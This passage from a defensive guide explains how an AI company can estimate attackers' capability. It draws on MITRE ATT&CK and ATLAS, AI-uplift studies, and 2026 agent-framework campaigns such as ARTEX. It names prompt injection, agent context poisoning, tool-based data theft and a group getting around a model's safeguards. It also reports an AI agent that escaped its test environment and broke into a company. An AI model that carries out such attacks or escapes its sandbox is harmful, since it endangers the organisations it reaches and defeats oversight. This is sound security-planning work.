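The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate for high-tier attackers, which is the least certain number in the table. If the company detects 20% of them, their share is 16%, and if it detects 5%, their share is 43%. Studies that keep only the detailed cases also need to correct for cases with too little evidence. If the company detects 10% of high-tier attackers and half of those leave enough evidence for a usable file, the effective rate is 5%. Chance also affects the estimate because it rests on only two high-tier cases. At the original rates,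 one case would give a share of 16%, and three would give 36%.

Companies can estimate detection rates for the lower tiers by having staff imitate ordinary attackers and counting how often the monitoring system detects them. This works less well for the top tier, since few companies employ anyone who can convincingly imitate a leading state service. Calculating the share with a low, a middle and a high detection rate is better than relying on one guess.

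The correction applies to the whole population of attackers and should not raise any individual attacker's score. It also fails when a tier has no recorded cases, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. A company that has never caught a state service would estimate that none has attacked it, even if it believed it would miss 99 out of 100. To estimate that tier, it needs evidence from outside its own records.

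## Reading capability from MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS

A company that has never caught a capable attacker can study what such attackers did to other organisations. ATT&CK and ATLAS are a good place to start, but neither catalogue rates a group's skill, so an analyst has to estimate it from the group's listed techniques. The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst weights and combines the techniques, and on how much anyone has published about the group.

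### From a group to a score

The analyst first picks groups that have attacked similar organisations. An AI company might pick GTG-1002, which targeted technology firms among others, and any group known for stealing research from software companies. The choice is limited. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) notes that ATT&CK's group pages cover state hackers and some large criminal operations, such as ransomware gangs. Amateurs and lone insiders are mostly missing, so the company needs other evidence about them.

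Next, the analyst lists the techniques each group has used, with the date and source of each. They should read the original reports, because a catalogue entry rarely shows who did the work. According to the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* conference, a talk on extracting techniques from public reports stressed the difference between what people did and what malware did automatically. A program bought from a criminal forum might carry out ten techniques by itself, which would be little evidence of the buyer's skill.

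Reports of attacks often leave out steps. *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues, 2025) examines 108 attacks on satellites, ground stations and the links between them. Most descriptions of these attacks came from the media and lacked technical detail, so the researchers filled the gaps with plausible techniques from ATT&CK and from SPARTA, a similar catalogue for space systems. This produced 6,206 possible sequences of techniques, an average of 57 for each attack. An analyst profiling one group can fill gaps in a similar way, marking each technique as "reported" or "assumed" and then scoring the group with and without the assumed ones.

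The analyst then rates the difficulty of each technique, combines the ratings, and states how confident they are. The confidence statement should mention the number of independent reports, their age, any techniques the analyst assumed, and any doubt about who was responsible. For example: "We rate the attacker at least 4 out of 5 for breaking into networks, with moderate confidence. We relied on two independent reports from 2026 and assumed no techniques, but the attribution is disputed."

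### Rating the difficulty of a technique

Many techniques are too broad to have a single difficulty. "Exploit Public-Facing Application" covers both someone who runs a published script against an old web server and someone who finds a previously unknown flaw. On the STIX scale the first person is "minimal" and the second at least "expert", but both get the same entry in ATT&CK. The analyst should therefore rate the exact procedure the group used. If a report says only that the group "exploited a web server", the analyst should give a range of ratings.

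Past campaigns can provide a first estimate. Saha and colleagues counted how many of the 152 groups in the April 2024 version of ATT&CK had used each technique. The most common technique was getting someone to open a malicious file, which 79 groups (52%) had used, while 147 techniques had only one known user. One simple weight is the share of groups that have not used a technique. The weight is 0.48 for opening a malicious file, 0.67 for disguising a file with a legitimate name (50 groups), and 0.99 for any technique with a single user.

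This weight is easy to calculate, but rare techniques aren't necessarily hard. Attackers may ignore a technique because it is useless or because an easier one works as well. A technique can also look rare because MITRE has only just added it. ATT&CK got its first entries for prompt injection in October 2026, so very few group pages will list them for a while, even though planting an instruction in a web page can take almost no skill. An analyst could instead check whether only highly capable groups have used the technique, but this becomes circular if those groups were rated by their techniques.

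An analyst can also use recorded campaigns to build an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into required steps and alternative ones. The analyst takes the routes from those campaigns and rates the difficulty of each step from 0 (trivial) to 1 (hardest known). A route is as difficult as its hardest step, and the whole attack is as difficult as its easiest route.

Suppose attackers can steal a model's weights by two routes. In the first, they phish an engineer (0.2), get past the second login check (0.5) and copy the files (0.3). This route is rated 0.5, the rating of its hardest step. In the second, they exploit an unknown flaw in the storage server (0.9) and copy the files (0.3), so the route is rated 0.9. The attack as a whole is rated 0.5 because an attacker needs only the easier route, but a group that took the second route has shown an ability of 0.9. The company should use 0.5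 to assess who could steal the weights and 0.9 to profile that group.

Rating a route by its hardest step leaves out the difficulty of completing several steps in a row. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of three independent steps, they complete all three only 12.5% of the time. This matters most for attackers who get a single try, because those who can easily retry each step will eventually get through.

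A third approach is to estimate the working time, money and risk of exposure that each technique involves for the attacker. Time and money have units, so the analyst can add them up, which isn't really valid for ordinal ratings. The difficulty is choosing which attacker to base the estimate on, since a state with reusable tools may need far less time and money than an outsider. An AI model can also cut weeks of programming to hours. The estimate should therefore state which tools and models the attacker is assumed to have.

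### Counting techniques or taking the hardest

Two invented campaigns show how much the rule for combining the ratings matters. In campaign A, the attackers use twelve easy techniques, each rated 0.2 and taking about half a day. In campaign B, they use two equally easy techniques and a new attack on the target's login software, which is rated 0.9 and took 40 days to develop.

| Rule | Campaign A | Campaign B | Who ranks first |
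|---|---|---|---|
| Number of techniques | 12 | 3 | A |
| Sum of ratings | 2.4 | 1.3 | A |
| Average rating | 0.20 | 0.43 | B |
| Hardest technique | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |
| Working days | 6 | 41 | B |

Counting techniques ranks campaign A first, while scoring each campaign by its hardest technique puts B well ahead. A capability score should rank B first, because attackers who can develop a new attack on login software could almost certainly learn to do what campaign A's attackers did, but it is doubtful that campaign A's attackers could learn to develop such an attack. Counting would also give GTG-1002 about the same score as dozens of medium-risk attackers, since Anthropic found that they used about as many techniques.

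Ranking campaigns by the sum also depends on arbitrary numbers. If the analyst had rated the easy techniques 0.05 instead of 0.2, which would be just as defensible, campaign A would total 0.6 and campaign B 1.0. Ranking by the hardest technique would still put B first, because it uses only the order of the ratings.

Scoring a group by its hardest technique has weaknesses too. One wrong entry can determine the whole score, for example if an analyst working from a vague news report assumes that the attackers used a previously unknown flaw. A tool that the group bought can also determine the score, even if the group could not have built it. The score can only rise as more reports appear, so a group that many companies investigate will tend to score higher than an equally capable group that few people study.

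A sensible compromise is to rate the group by the hardest technique that good evidence shows it carried out itself, and to report the second hardest as a check. If the two are rated 0.9 and 0.8, a mistake about one would barely change the assessment. If they are rated 0.9 and 0.2, the analyst should examine the first closely. Bought or borrowed tools still count towards the group's capability, but not towards its sophistication.

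The number of techniques is still worth recording, though not as a measure of skill. The attackers in campaign A may have shown that they can carry out an operation from the first email to the theft of files, while those in campaign B may have got through the login page and not known what to do next. Listing the tactics each group completed would show this difference better than counting techniques.

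Ear and colleagues measure an attack's sophistication separately from its consequences. They conclude that attacks of average sophistication have been effective against space systems, so it would be a mistake to ignore groups with modest scores. They also find that attacks have become more sophisticated, perhaps because defences have improved. This trend is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to reconstruct many of the techniques.

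### What the group pages leave out

All these methods assume that a group's page is a fair record of what it does. Saha and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Only 52 of the 152 groups, or 34.2%, had even one technique that no other group had used. Of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques in the catalogue, 388 had no link to any group, so only about 54% appeared in any group's profile. (The introduction to their paper accidentally reverses this figure, but the detailed counts are clear.)

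The 839 techniques include 202 for attacking phones and industrial equipment, which may account for part of the gap. But even if none of those 202 had a known user, at least 186 of the 637 techniques for company networks would also have none. Saha and colleagues presume that MITRE added these techniques because somebody had seen attackers use them. If so, known or unknown groups are using many techniques that no group's page mentions.

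An analyst therefore can't safely infer a group from the techniques used in an attack and then give the attacker that group's score. Suppose a company finds signs of a malicious attachment, a PowerShell script and a disguised file. Dozens of groups have used each of these. The best match will often be a group with a very long list of techniques, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group, which had 92, because a long list matches almost any ordinary intrusion. The company could then prepare for a state service when its attacker was a small-time criminal.

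The length of a group's page also depends on how much publicity the group receives. Half of the groups had 14 or fewer techniques listed, a quarter had at most 7, and four had none. Saha and colleagues explain that threat reports concentrate on notorious groups, which leaves the others with sparse profiles. A group with 7 techniques may have a small repertoire or may appear in only one or two reports. An analyst should treat its score as a minimum and widen the range above it.

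Software identifies groups better than techniques do, but less well than ATT&CK suggests. In ATT&CK, 73% of groups used at least one program that no other group used. In Malpedia, a malware database covering 800 groups, the figure was 24%. Combining both sources and adding exploited vulnerabilities and extra techniques from the underlying reports still left 64% of groups with nothing unique.

A tool thought to be unique to one group can also turn up in another group's campaign. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes a 2024 espionage campaign in which the group MirrorFace used UPPERCUT, malware that analysts had thought was exclusive to menuPass. In a different campaign that year, overlapping tools suggested that several groups linked to China may have had a common supplier. If a supplier wrote a group's tools, the capability score should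 credit the group with access to a good supplier but not with the programming.

When investigators disagree about who carried out an attack, its techniques can move from one group's ATT&CK page to another's. In December 2025, attackers tried to destroy data at Polish energy companies using two previously undocumented programs. Some investigators linked the attack to a group in Russia's domestic security service, while others attributed the destructive part to a military intelligence group. Whichever group is held responsible will look more capable. Until the dispute is settled, an analyst could score the campaign separately and show how each group's profile would change if that group were responsible.

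The pages are also out of date, because MITRE adds campaigns only after somebody has published a report on them. MirrorFace's campaign ended in September 2024 and entered ATT&CK in April 2026, about nineteen months later. For GTG-1002's campaign, the gap was about seven months. A group can learn a lot in that time, especially with better AI models, so the analyst should look for newer reports before scoring the group.

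### When analysts map the same incident differently

Two people who read the same report can list different techniques, even for a single phishing email written with AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes separate techniques for asking an AI service about a target, generating written content, impersonating a trusted person and faking the sender's address. Phishing itself is another. A careful analyst could list all five, while a colleague who cares mainly about how the attacker got in might list only phishing, and neither would be wrong.

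Saha and colleagues found a similar difference on a larger scale. They extracted the technique identifiers written in the reports that ATT&CK cites, and found more than MITRE had recorded from those reports. They suggest the reason is that people at ATT&CK process the reports by hand. Some of the extra identifiers may have been mentioned only as background, so they may not all be omissions by MITRE. Still, a group's technique count depends on who did the mapping.

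An organisation can measure the problem by having two analysts map the same incident separately. The Jaccard index is the number of techniques both analysts listed divided by the number at least one of them listed. If one analyst lists 10 techniques, the other lists 8, and 6 are on both lists, the index is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. The analysts agree on only half of the techniques, even though their counts are fairly close.

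Such disagreements directly change a count of techniques, but they change a score based on the hardest technique only if the analysts disagree about that technique. This is another reason to prefer the score. Analysts who use it should focus on settling the two or three hardest entries and not worry much about whether the attacker "discovered system information". Even if they agree on the mapping, they can still disagree about capability, because they may rate the same technique differently.

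Changes to the catalogue create similar problems. Version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE explains in its release notes. Hiding from security software now comes under Stealth, and disabling it comes under Defense Impairment. A group that does both is therefore credited with one more tactic than under version 18, even though its capability hasn't changed. A profile should state which version the analyst used, and the analyst should remap old incidents before comparing them with new ones.

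### What ATT&CK has added on AI

MITRE released version 19 in April 2026 and version 20 in October. The AI techniques in version 19 mainly concern attackers who use AI as a tool. "Query Public AI Services" covers using a chatbot to research a target, for example to find employees' contact details or learn which software a company uses. "Generate Content" covers producing fake documents, voices, images and videos, with or without AI. Version 19 also added GTG-1002's campaign.

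These entries are weak evidence of skill, because almost anybody can ask a chatbot about a company, and a state service and a teenager would get the same entry for doing so. They are more useful as a reminder to check for uplift. For example, if a group used AI to write its emails, flawless use of the victim's language is not evidence that the group employs native speakers.

Version 20 of ATT&CK added more attacks on AI systems. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, an online study guide, marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques. An attacker injects a prompt directly by typing instructions into the model, or indirectly by hiding them in something the model will read. Both techniques come under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code, which fits when the model is an agent that can act on the instructions. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*,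 a Japanese news report, adds that version 20 covers stealing data through AI agents. MITRE also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems.

These additions only partly fix the problem that Guru and colleagues identified with GTG-1002, whose strength was using AI agents to link ordinary techniques. A list of techniques doesn't show how well a group organises its agents. Two groups could have identical lists even if one needed fifty people and the other three people and some agents. Alongside the techniques, the analyst should therefore record the number of people, the number of simultaneous targets and the share of work done by AI.

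### How large ATLAS is now

ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK but has grown quickly. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data has 16 tactics. The newest, Lateral Movement, covers moving between parts of an organisation's AI systems, such as from a shared notebook to the store of finished models. Expel counted 178 techniques and sub-techniques in August, compared with MITRE's count of 112 in September 2025. EC-Council, a security training company, gives a figure of 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques and comes from a slightly earlier version. It also counts 57 case studies, up from 33 in September 2025.

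Some of this growth reflects new effort by contributors, so it doesn't show how fast attacks are increasing. Cunningham and Dotter report that between 2024 and April 2026, a project run by MITRE with sixteen companies helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, so an analyst who last checked it in the spring could easily have missed an important attack.

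Many of the additions concern AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with Zenity, which sells security for agents. The table shows most of them, with an estimate of what an attacker needs to use each one.

| Techniques added in September 2025 | What the attacker does | What the attacker mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants misleading content in an agent's memory or in a conversation | A way to get text in front of the agent |
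| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out which tools and knowledge an agent has and what activates it | Access to the agent, and patience |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the agent's settings | Permission to edit them, or a stolen account |
| RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Finds passwords in documents the agent can search, or in its settings | Access to the agent or its settings |
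| Data from AI Services; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Collects data through the agent, then uses the agent's tools to send it out | An agent with broad permissions |

Most of these require access more than technical skill. A profile based on skill alone would underrate someone who can send emails to a company's agent or edit a document it reads. In early 2026 MITRE added another technique, AI Service API, in which attackers use a legitimate AI service as part of their own infrastructure. Zenity says this helps them stay hidden because the traffic goes to a service the victim may already use. Using an AI service this way probably takes more programming skill than planting text.

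ATT&CK and ATLAS now both cover prompt injection, so an analyst who uses both has to avoid counting it twice. Many ATLAS entries link to the matching ATT&CK entry, which helps. But ATLAS version 2026.07 came out before ATT&CK added its prompt injection techniques, so the analyst has to match those by hand or check a later version.

### Maturity labels and case studies

The ATLAS labels "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized" do not measure how difficult a technique is. A technique that has worked only in a laboratory is not necessarily harder than one that criminals already use. MITRE rates reading a target's technical blog as only "Feasible", although anyone with a web browser can do it. It rates copying a model through its public interface as "Realized", although this can be difficult and expensive against a well-defended developer.

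The labels reflect evidence that a technique has been used, so one real incident is enough for "Realized", whether the attacker was a student or an intelligence service. A sub-technique can also have a different label from its parent technique. Acquiring public AI artifacts is "Realized", for example, but the sub-technique for acquiring datasets is only "Demonstrated". An analyst should therefore look up the exact sub-technique.

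The labels are more useful for deciding how much to trust a claim about attackers. At least one attacker can carry out a "Realized" technique, and a capable attacker could probably repeat a "Demonstrated" one, especially if the testers published their code. A "Feasible" technique may depend on conditions that exist only in a laboratory, or it may be so ordinary that nobody has documented a real case. The analyst has to read the entry to find out which.

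Before using the ATLAS case studies, an analyst should also sort them by who carried out the attack, and keep tests by researchers separate from incidents with a victim. The case studies include exercises such as Microsoft's 2020 attack on its own cloud system, and the four OpenClaw cases also came from researchers. EC-Council describes all 57 as "real-world", but an analyst who counted them all as hostile attacks would overestimate how much real attackers have done.

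A research case can still help with a profile because researchers usually explain what they needed, while criminals rarely publish how many attempts they made, what they spent on computing or what access they started with. If two researchers with ordinary laptops took control of an agent in an afternoon, a company can reasonably assume that a competent criminal could too. It should not assume that an outsider could repeat an attack that researchers developed over six months with access to the model's weights.

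ATLAS has no group pages like those in ATT&CK, so the analyst can't start from a list of likely attackers and will find it easier to start from the attack. A company with an agent that reads customers' emails could filter ATLAS for techniques that apply to agents, find the case studies closest to its system, and list what each attack required. It could then compare each requirement with the capabilities of the attackers it has already profiled. A criminal group with a low score for machine learning but a steady supply of stolen email accounts might meet every requirement for a prompt injection and none for poisoning the training data.

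## Estimating capability that attackers have not yet shown

Case files and catalogues describe past attacks, and some are published more than a year later. A company that protects its models expects the defences to last for several years. Better AI tools may let a small criminal group do what used to take a large one, so a profile can go out of date before the company has finished building defences based on it. The analyst therefore has to estimate uplift in advance, including from models that attackers have not used yet.

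### What agent frameworks did for attackers in 2026

The most useful recent evidence concerns agent frameworks, which connect language models to hacking tools and coordinate several AI agents towards a goal set by the operator. Attackers have adopted several that developers designed for authorised security tests. The best known is ARTEX, which the developer Autumn-27 published on GitHub on 26 July 2026. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers were using it within weeks. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies and rebranded versions are still circulating.

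Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises defenders on intrusions of this kind. About two weeks later, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from basic prompting to systems of several agents. Geller's *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (2026) reports that Google called this shift a "critical inflection point".

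Very different attackers use these frameworks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with them, and that one Chinese group was building its own. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Microsoft has linked ARTEX to state hackers from China and North Korea. An analyst who finds traces of ARTEX in a network therefore learns very little about the attacker's tier.

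The frameworks most clearly reduced the people and time that attacks needed. Zorz describes a campaign in which a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator steering the agents at key decisions. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) mentions intrusions that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

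Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft investigated, in which the attacker used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI. Queries of subscriber records began within seven minutes of the first recorded command. When the provider's network blocked direct outbound connections, the framework set up another route within minutes. This response to a block would score at least 2 under the coding scheme for case files, but the framework was mainly responsible for it. Microsoft's timings also exclude any preparation, which may have taken much longer.

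The evidence on skill is more mixed. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions. Google also found a system it named exploit_agent, which monitors security updates to popular web software, identifies the flaw each update repairs, then writes and launches an attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. On the STIX scale, building tools for publicly known flaws is "advanced" work. But Google discovered the system because its operators left a server exposed to the internet, a mistake that gets the lowest code for errors.

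Google found that even with the frameworks, attackers still got in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems. The frameworks were also faster but less stealthy, and left traces that made them easier to catch. Many AI-written attacks fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

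An attacker who breaks into many weakly defended organisations has not shown that it could steal weights from a well-guarded one. The FBI notes that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. For an AI company, this is a strong reason to expect that even a weak group will find a forgotten server, but a much weaker reason to expect that the group could get from there to the weights.

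Counts of this activity can be too low or too high. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) describes findings by the security company Censys that ARTEX use may extend far beyond the reported campaigns. The FBI cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that were open to the internet in early November, but some of these may belong to legitimate testers. Even an actual intrusion may not be the work of an attacker. In one case, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from its test environment and accidentally broke into a software company. Accounts of the same campaign can also differ. Zorz reports that a Chinese state-aligned group attempted to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, while the FBI says the campaign "enabled access" to that many. An analyst should record the attempts and look for evidence of how many succeeded.

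### Estimating uplift step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They first use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. For each kind of attack, they estimate four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They also divide each kind of attack into steps using ATT&CK and estimate the chance of completing each step.

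Experts then estimate how these factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of security tasks for AI. In a Delphi study, nine experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. For other kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

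Each estimate comes with a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, combines the values into a yearly loss, and repeats this many times for each expert. The results show how uncertain the total is. The invented figures below show one such calculation with and without AI.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
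| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $8 million | $36 million | 4.5 times |

The increases multiply, so the damage more than quadruples even though no factor doubles. Murray and colleagues similarly found that all four factors contributed to the increase and that none was the main cause across the nine models. AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future AI that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so an analyst can't just move every amateur up a tier and leave state attackers where they are.

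For a profile, the chance of success matters more than the total, because the number of attackers doesn't measure how capable any one of them is, and the damage depends largely on the victim. Suppose the 4% chance in the table comes from three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%. If AI raises only the last to 30%, the overall chance becomes 6%. The analyst can then look up the attribute that step depends on and revise only that.

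The method's main advantage for forecasting is that it ties the estimates to benchmark scores, so when a new model scores higher, the analyst can read off a new estimate without assembling the experts again. But the experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for a forecast. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities.

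The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they often predicted much less uplift in quantities and were more confident. Agreement among the simulated experts is therefore not a good reason to trust a narrow range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but an organisation can still use the structure with its own estimates.

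### Looking for the expensive stages

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, ask which parts of an attack have kept weaker attackers out because they cost so much time, money or expertise. If AI makes one of these bottlenecks cheap, many more people can carry out the attack. The framework, from Google DeepMind, has four stages:

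1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, to choose seven representative types, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks. They analysed timelines of real intrusions and asked experts to compare the costs of different phases in past cases.
3. Test whether a model can make a bottleneck cheaper. The measures include the time it takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.
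4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the cost of the whole attack.

Suppose a skilled person needs 100 days to steal a model's weights: 5 to research the company, 60 to find a flaw, 20 to write a working exploit and 15 to reach the weights and copy them. A model that does the research ten times faster saves only 4.5 days, but one that finds flaws ten times faster saves 54 and cuts the total to 46. Writing the exploit is then the longest stage, so the analyst should look next for models that speed it up.

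When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including only 1 of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That result is now out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

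RAND allows an amateur operation (OC1) a total budget of $1,000, so even the lowest tier can now pay for work that used to be a bottleneck. But the tests don't show that every amateur could do this work, because the researchers who ran them knew what to ask for. The model also worked from published fixes, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Google's data suggest that attacks on unknown flaws are becoming more common too. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws being exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of those attackers used AI.

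A state with reusable tools has lower costs than a small gang, so the company should estimate bottlenecks separately for each attacker it profiles. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing tests of AI models concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and staying inside a network. A company that relies on published test results could miss a fall in the cost of these neglected stages.

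### Asking whether the tools exist yet

Both methods take considerable work. The Graph of Effort is quicker because it uses yes-or-no questions about ready-made AI tools, datasets and training setups. It also suits forecasting if the analyst dates each answer and notes what would change it. For example, an analyst who found no ready-made tool for some stage in June 2026 should have checked again in August, after ARTEX appeared. The analyst can also add a forecast to each "no", such as "probably yes by next summer".

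An analyst should count a tool as ready-made only if somebody other than its maker has used it successfully against a similar target. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws existed within days, but most were useless, and an analyst who counted them as ready-made tools would have wrongly set the attacker's effort at 0. Even when a tool passes this test, an effort of 0 means only that using AI at that stage is easy. The attacker may still lack something else, such as a login.

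It makes sense to start with the yes-or-no questions for every stage of the attacks a company fears, then estimate costs for the stages where an answer has changed or soon might. The full simulation is worth running mainly when someone needs to estimate damage in money, such as to compare several large security investments.

### How soon attackers get models that nobody can withdraw

The provider of a closed model can ban attackers who use it, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts. But attackers can run a model with public weights on their own computers, where no provider can ban them or enforce a safeguard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in an evaluation.

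The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore gives a rough idea of how long bans can delay a new capability. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for two open models released in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, so their difference doesn't show whether the gap has since changed. For AI capability in general, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in 2026. An analyst who used that figure for hacking would probably expect new abilities to spread slightly earlier than they will.

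Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January that can cheaply do something only experts could do before. Open-weight models may match it by July or August. Someone then has to build the model into a convenient tool, but ARTEX shows that attackers can adopt a published tool within weeks. A company that needs a year to build new defences should plan as if ordinary criminal groups already had this capability.

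The delay can be shorter for some attackers. GTG-1002 got around a closed model's safeguards while the model was still among the best available, and a state that steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. The delay can also be longer, because the gap is an average over many tasks and open models may take much longer to match a particular skill. AISI also measures the gap from a closed model's release, so it doesn't count models that developers keep private.

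Attackers don't always want the best model. The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX ran mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because these models were capable enough, were fairly cheap and had no observable safeguards against requests presented as security testing. If models some months behind the best are good enough for many attacks, banning people from the leading models will do little to stop those attacks.

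### Which attributes AI replaces

AI does not raise every attribute equally, so the analyst should revise them one at a time.

| Attribute | How far AI can replace it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Largely for routine steps and published flaws | Staying hidden, telling good results from bad ones, and beating strong defences |
| People | Largely, since a few operators can direct many agents | Recruiting insiders, laundering money and other work between people |
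| Time | Largely for searching and programming | Waiting for an opening or for an insider's trust |
| Money | Partly, because labour gets cheaper | Paying for models, servers and accounts |
| Access | Little, although agents can find passwords that somebody has leaked | Getting into systems whose owners have left no opening |
| Physical presence | Very little | Entering a building, or planting or removing equipment |

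The 2026 cases best support the rows on skill, people and time. They support the row on access less clearly. Microsoft described an agent that went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes, so AI can help an attacker quickly exploit a company's carelessness to gain access, but it can't use a password that nobody has leaked. The last row is an inference, because the Google and FBI findings concern intrusions over networks. AI could still help to plan a burglary or write a convincing message to an employee.

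Anthropic considers a group's skill at directing agents a better guide to risk than its technical skill. Skill at directing agents also matters for forecasting, because a group that has it will gain more from the next model than one that doesn't.

The analyst should keep an attacker's own abilities separate from its abilities with AI. If the criminal group that scored 3 for skill, 3 for money, 3 for people and 2 for access starts using a good agent framework, the raters might give it a 4 for both skill and people with AI. Its sophistication is still 3, and the two higher scores will drop back to 3 if it loses the tool. With the tool, it would qualify for an attack from outside that requires at least 4 for skill, 3 for money and 4 for people, but it still couldn't carry out the theft from inside that requires a 4 for access.

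Time needs different treatment. The questionnaire gives high scores to attackers who can keep going for months. A faster tool shortens the attack but doesn't make the attacker more patient, so the analyst should lower the time that the attack requires and leave the attacker's time score unchanged.

Analysts can also easily count uplift twice. Murray and colleagues add AI's effect to a baseline without AI, but a case file from late 2026 often describes an attacker who was already using AI. Adding the full uplift estimate to that attacker's score would count the same help again. The analyst should add only the improvement of newer models over the one the attacker used.

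### When to rescore

A company doesn't need to redo every profile whenever a developer releases a model. The following events justify rescoring the attributes they affect.

| Event | What to rescore | When |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model makes a bottleneck much cheaper | Skill or people, for attackers who can get around safeguards or steal the model | Immediately, with a forecast for everyone else in four to seven months |
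| An open-weight model can do the same | Skill or people, for every attacker who could run it | Within weeks |
| Somebody publishes a working tool that needs little expertise | Skill and people, especially for the lower tiers | Within weeks |
| An attacker recruits an insider, obtains a login or breaks into a supplier | Access and target knowledge | Immediately |
| A case file shows an attacker doing something its score says it can't | The attribute concerned, after checking what AI did | As soon as the evidence is reliable |
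| The company gives an AI agent wider permissions or connects it to new data | What each attack on that agent requires | Before the change |

The company should also review its forecasts every three months, even if nothing on the list seems to have happened. Open models lag closed ones by about six months, so a yearly review could miss the whole period in which a new ability spreads from a few attackers to many.

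News that a known group has used ARTEX is a reason to review the group's file, but not to raise its score automatically, because criminals and state services both use the program. A model's record benchmark result matters only if the model can now do something that an attacker was previously limited by being unable to do. If the company raised its scores after every such announcement, it would pay for defences against attackers who had become no more dangerous to it.

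## Using the profile to choose defences

A profile is worth making only if it changes what a company buys, builds or tests. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offers the most detailed method for using a profile to choose defences. It estimates which attacks each tier of attacker could carry out, then assigns defences to five security levels that match the tiers.

### How RAND rated the attacks

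RAND gave each of its 38 routes to a model's weights a score from 1 to 5 for every tier. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the rows:

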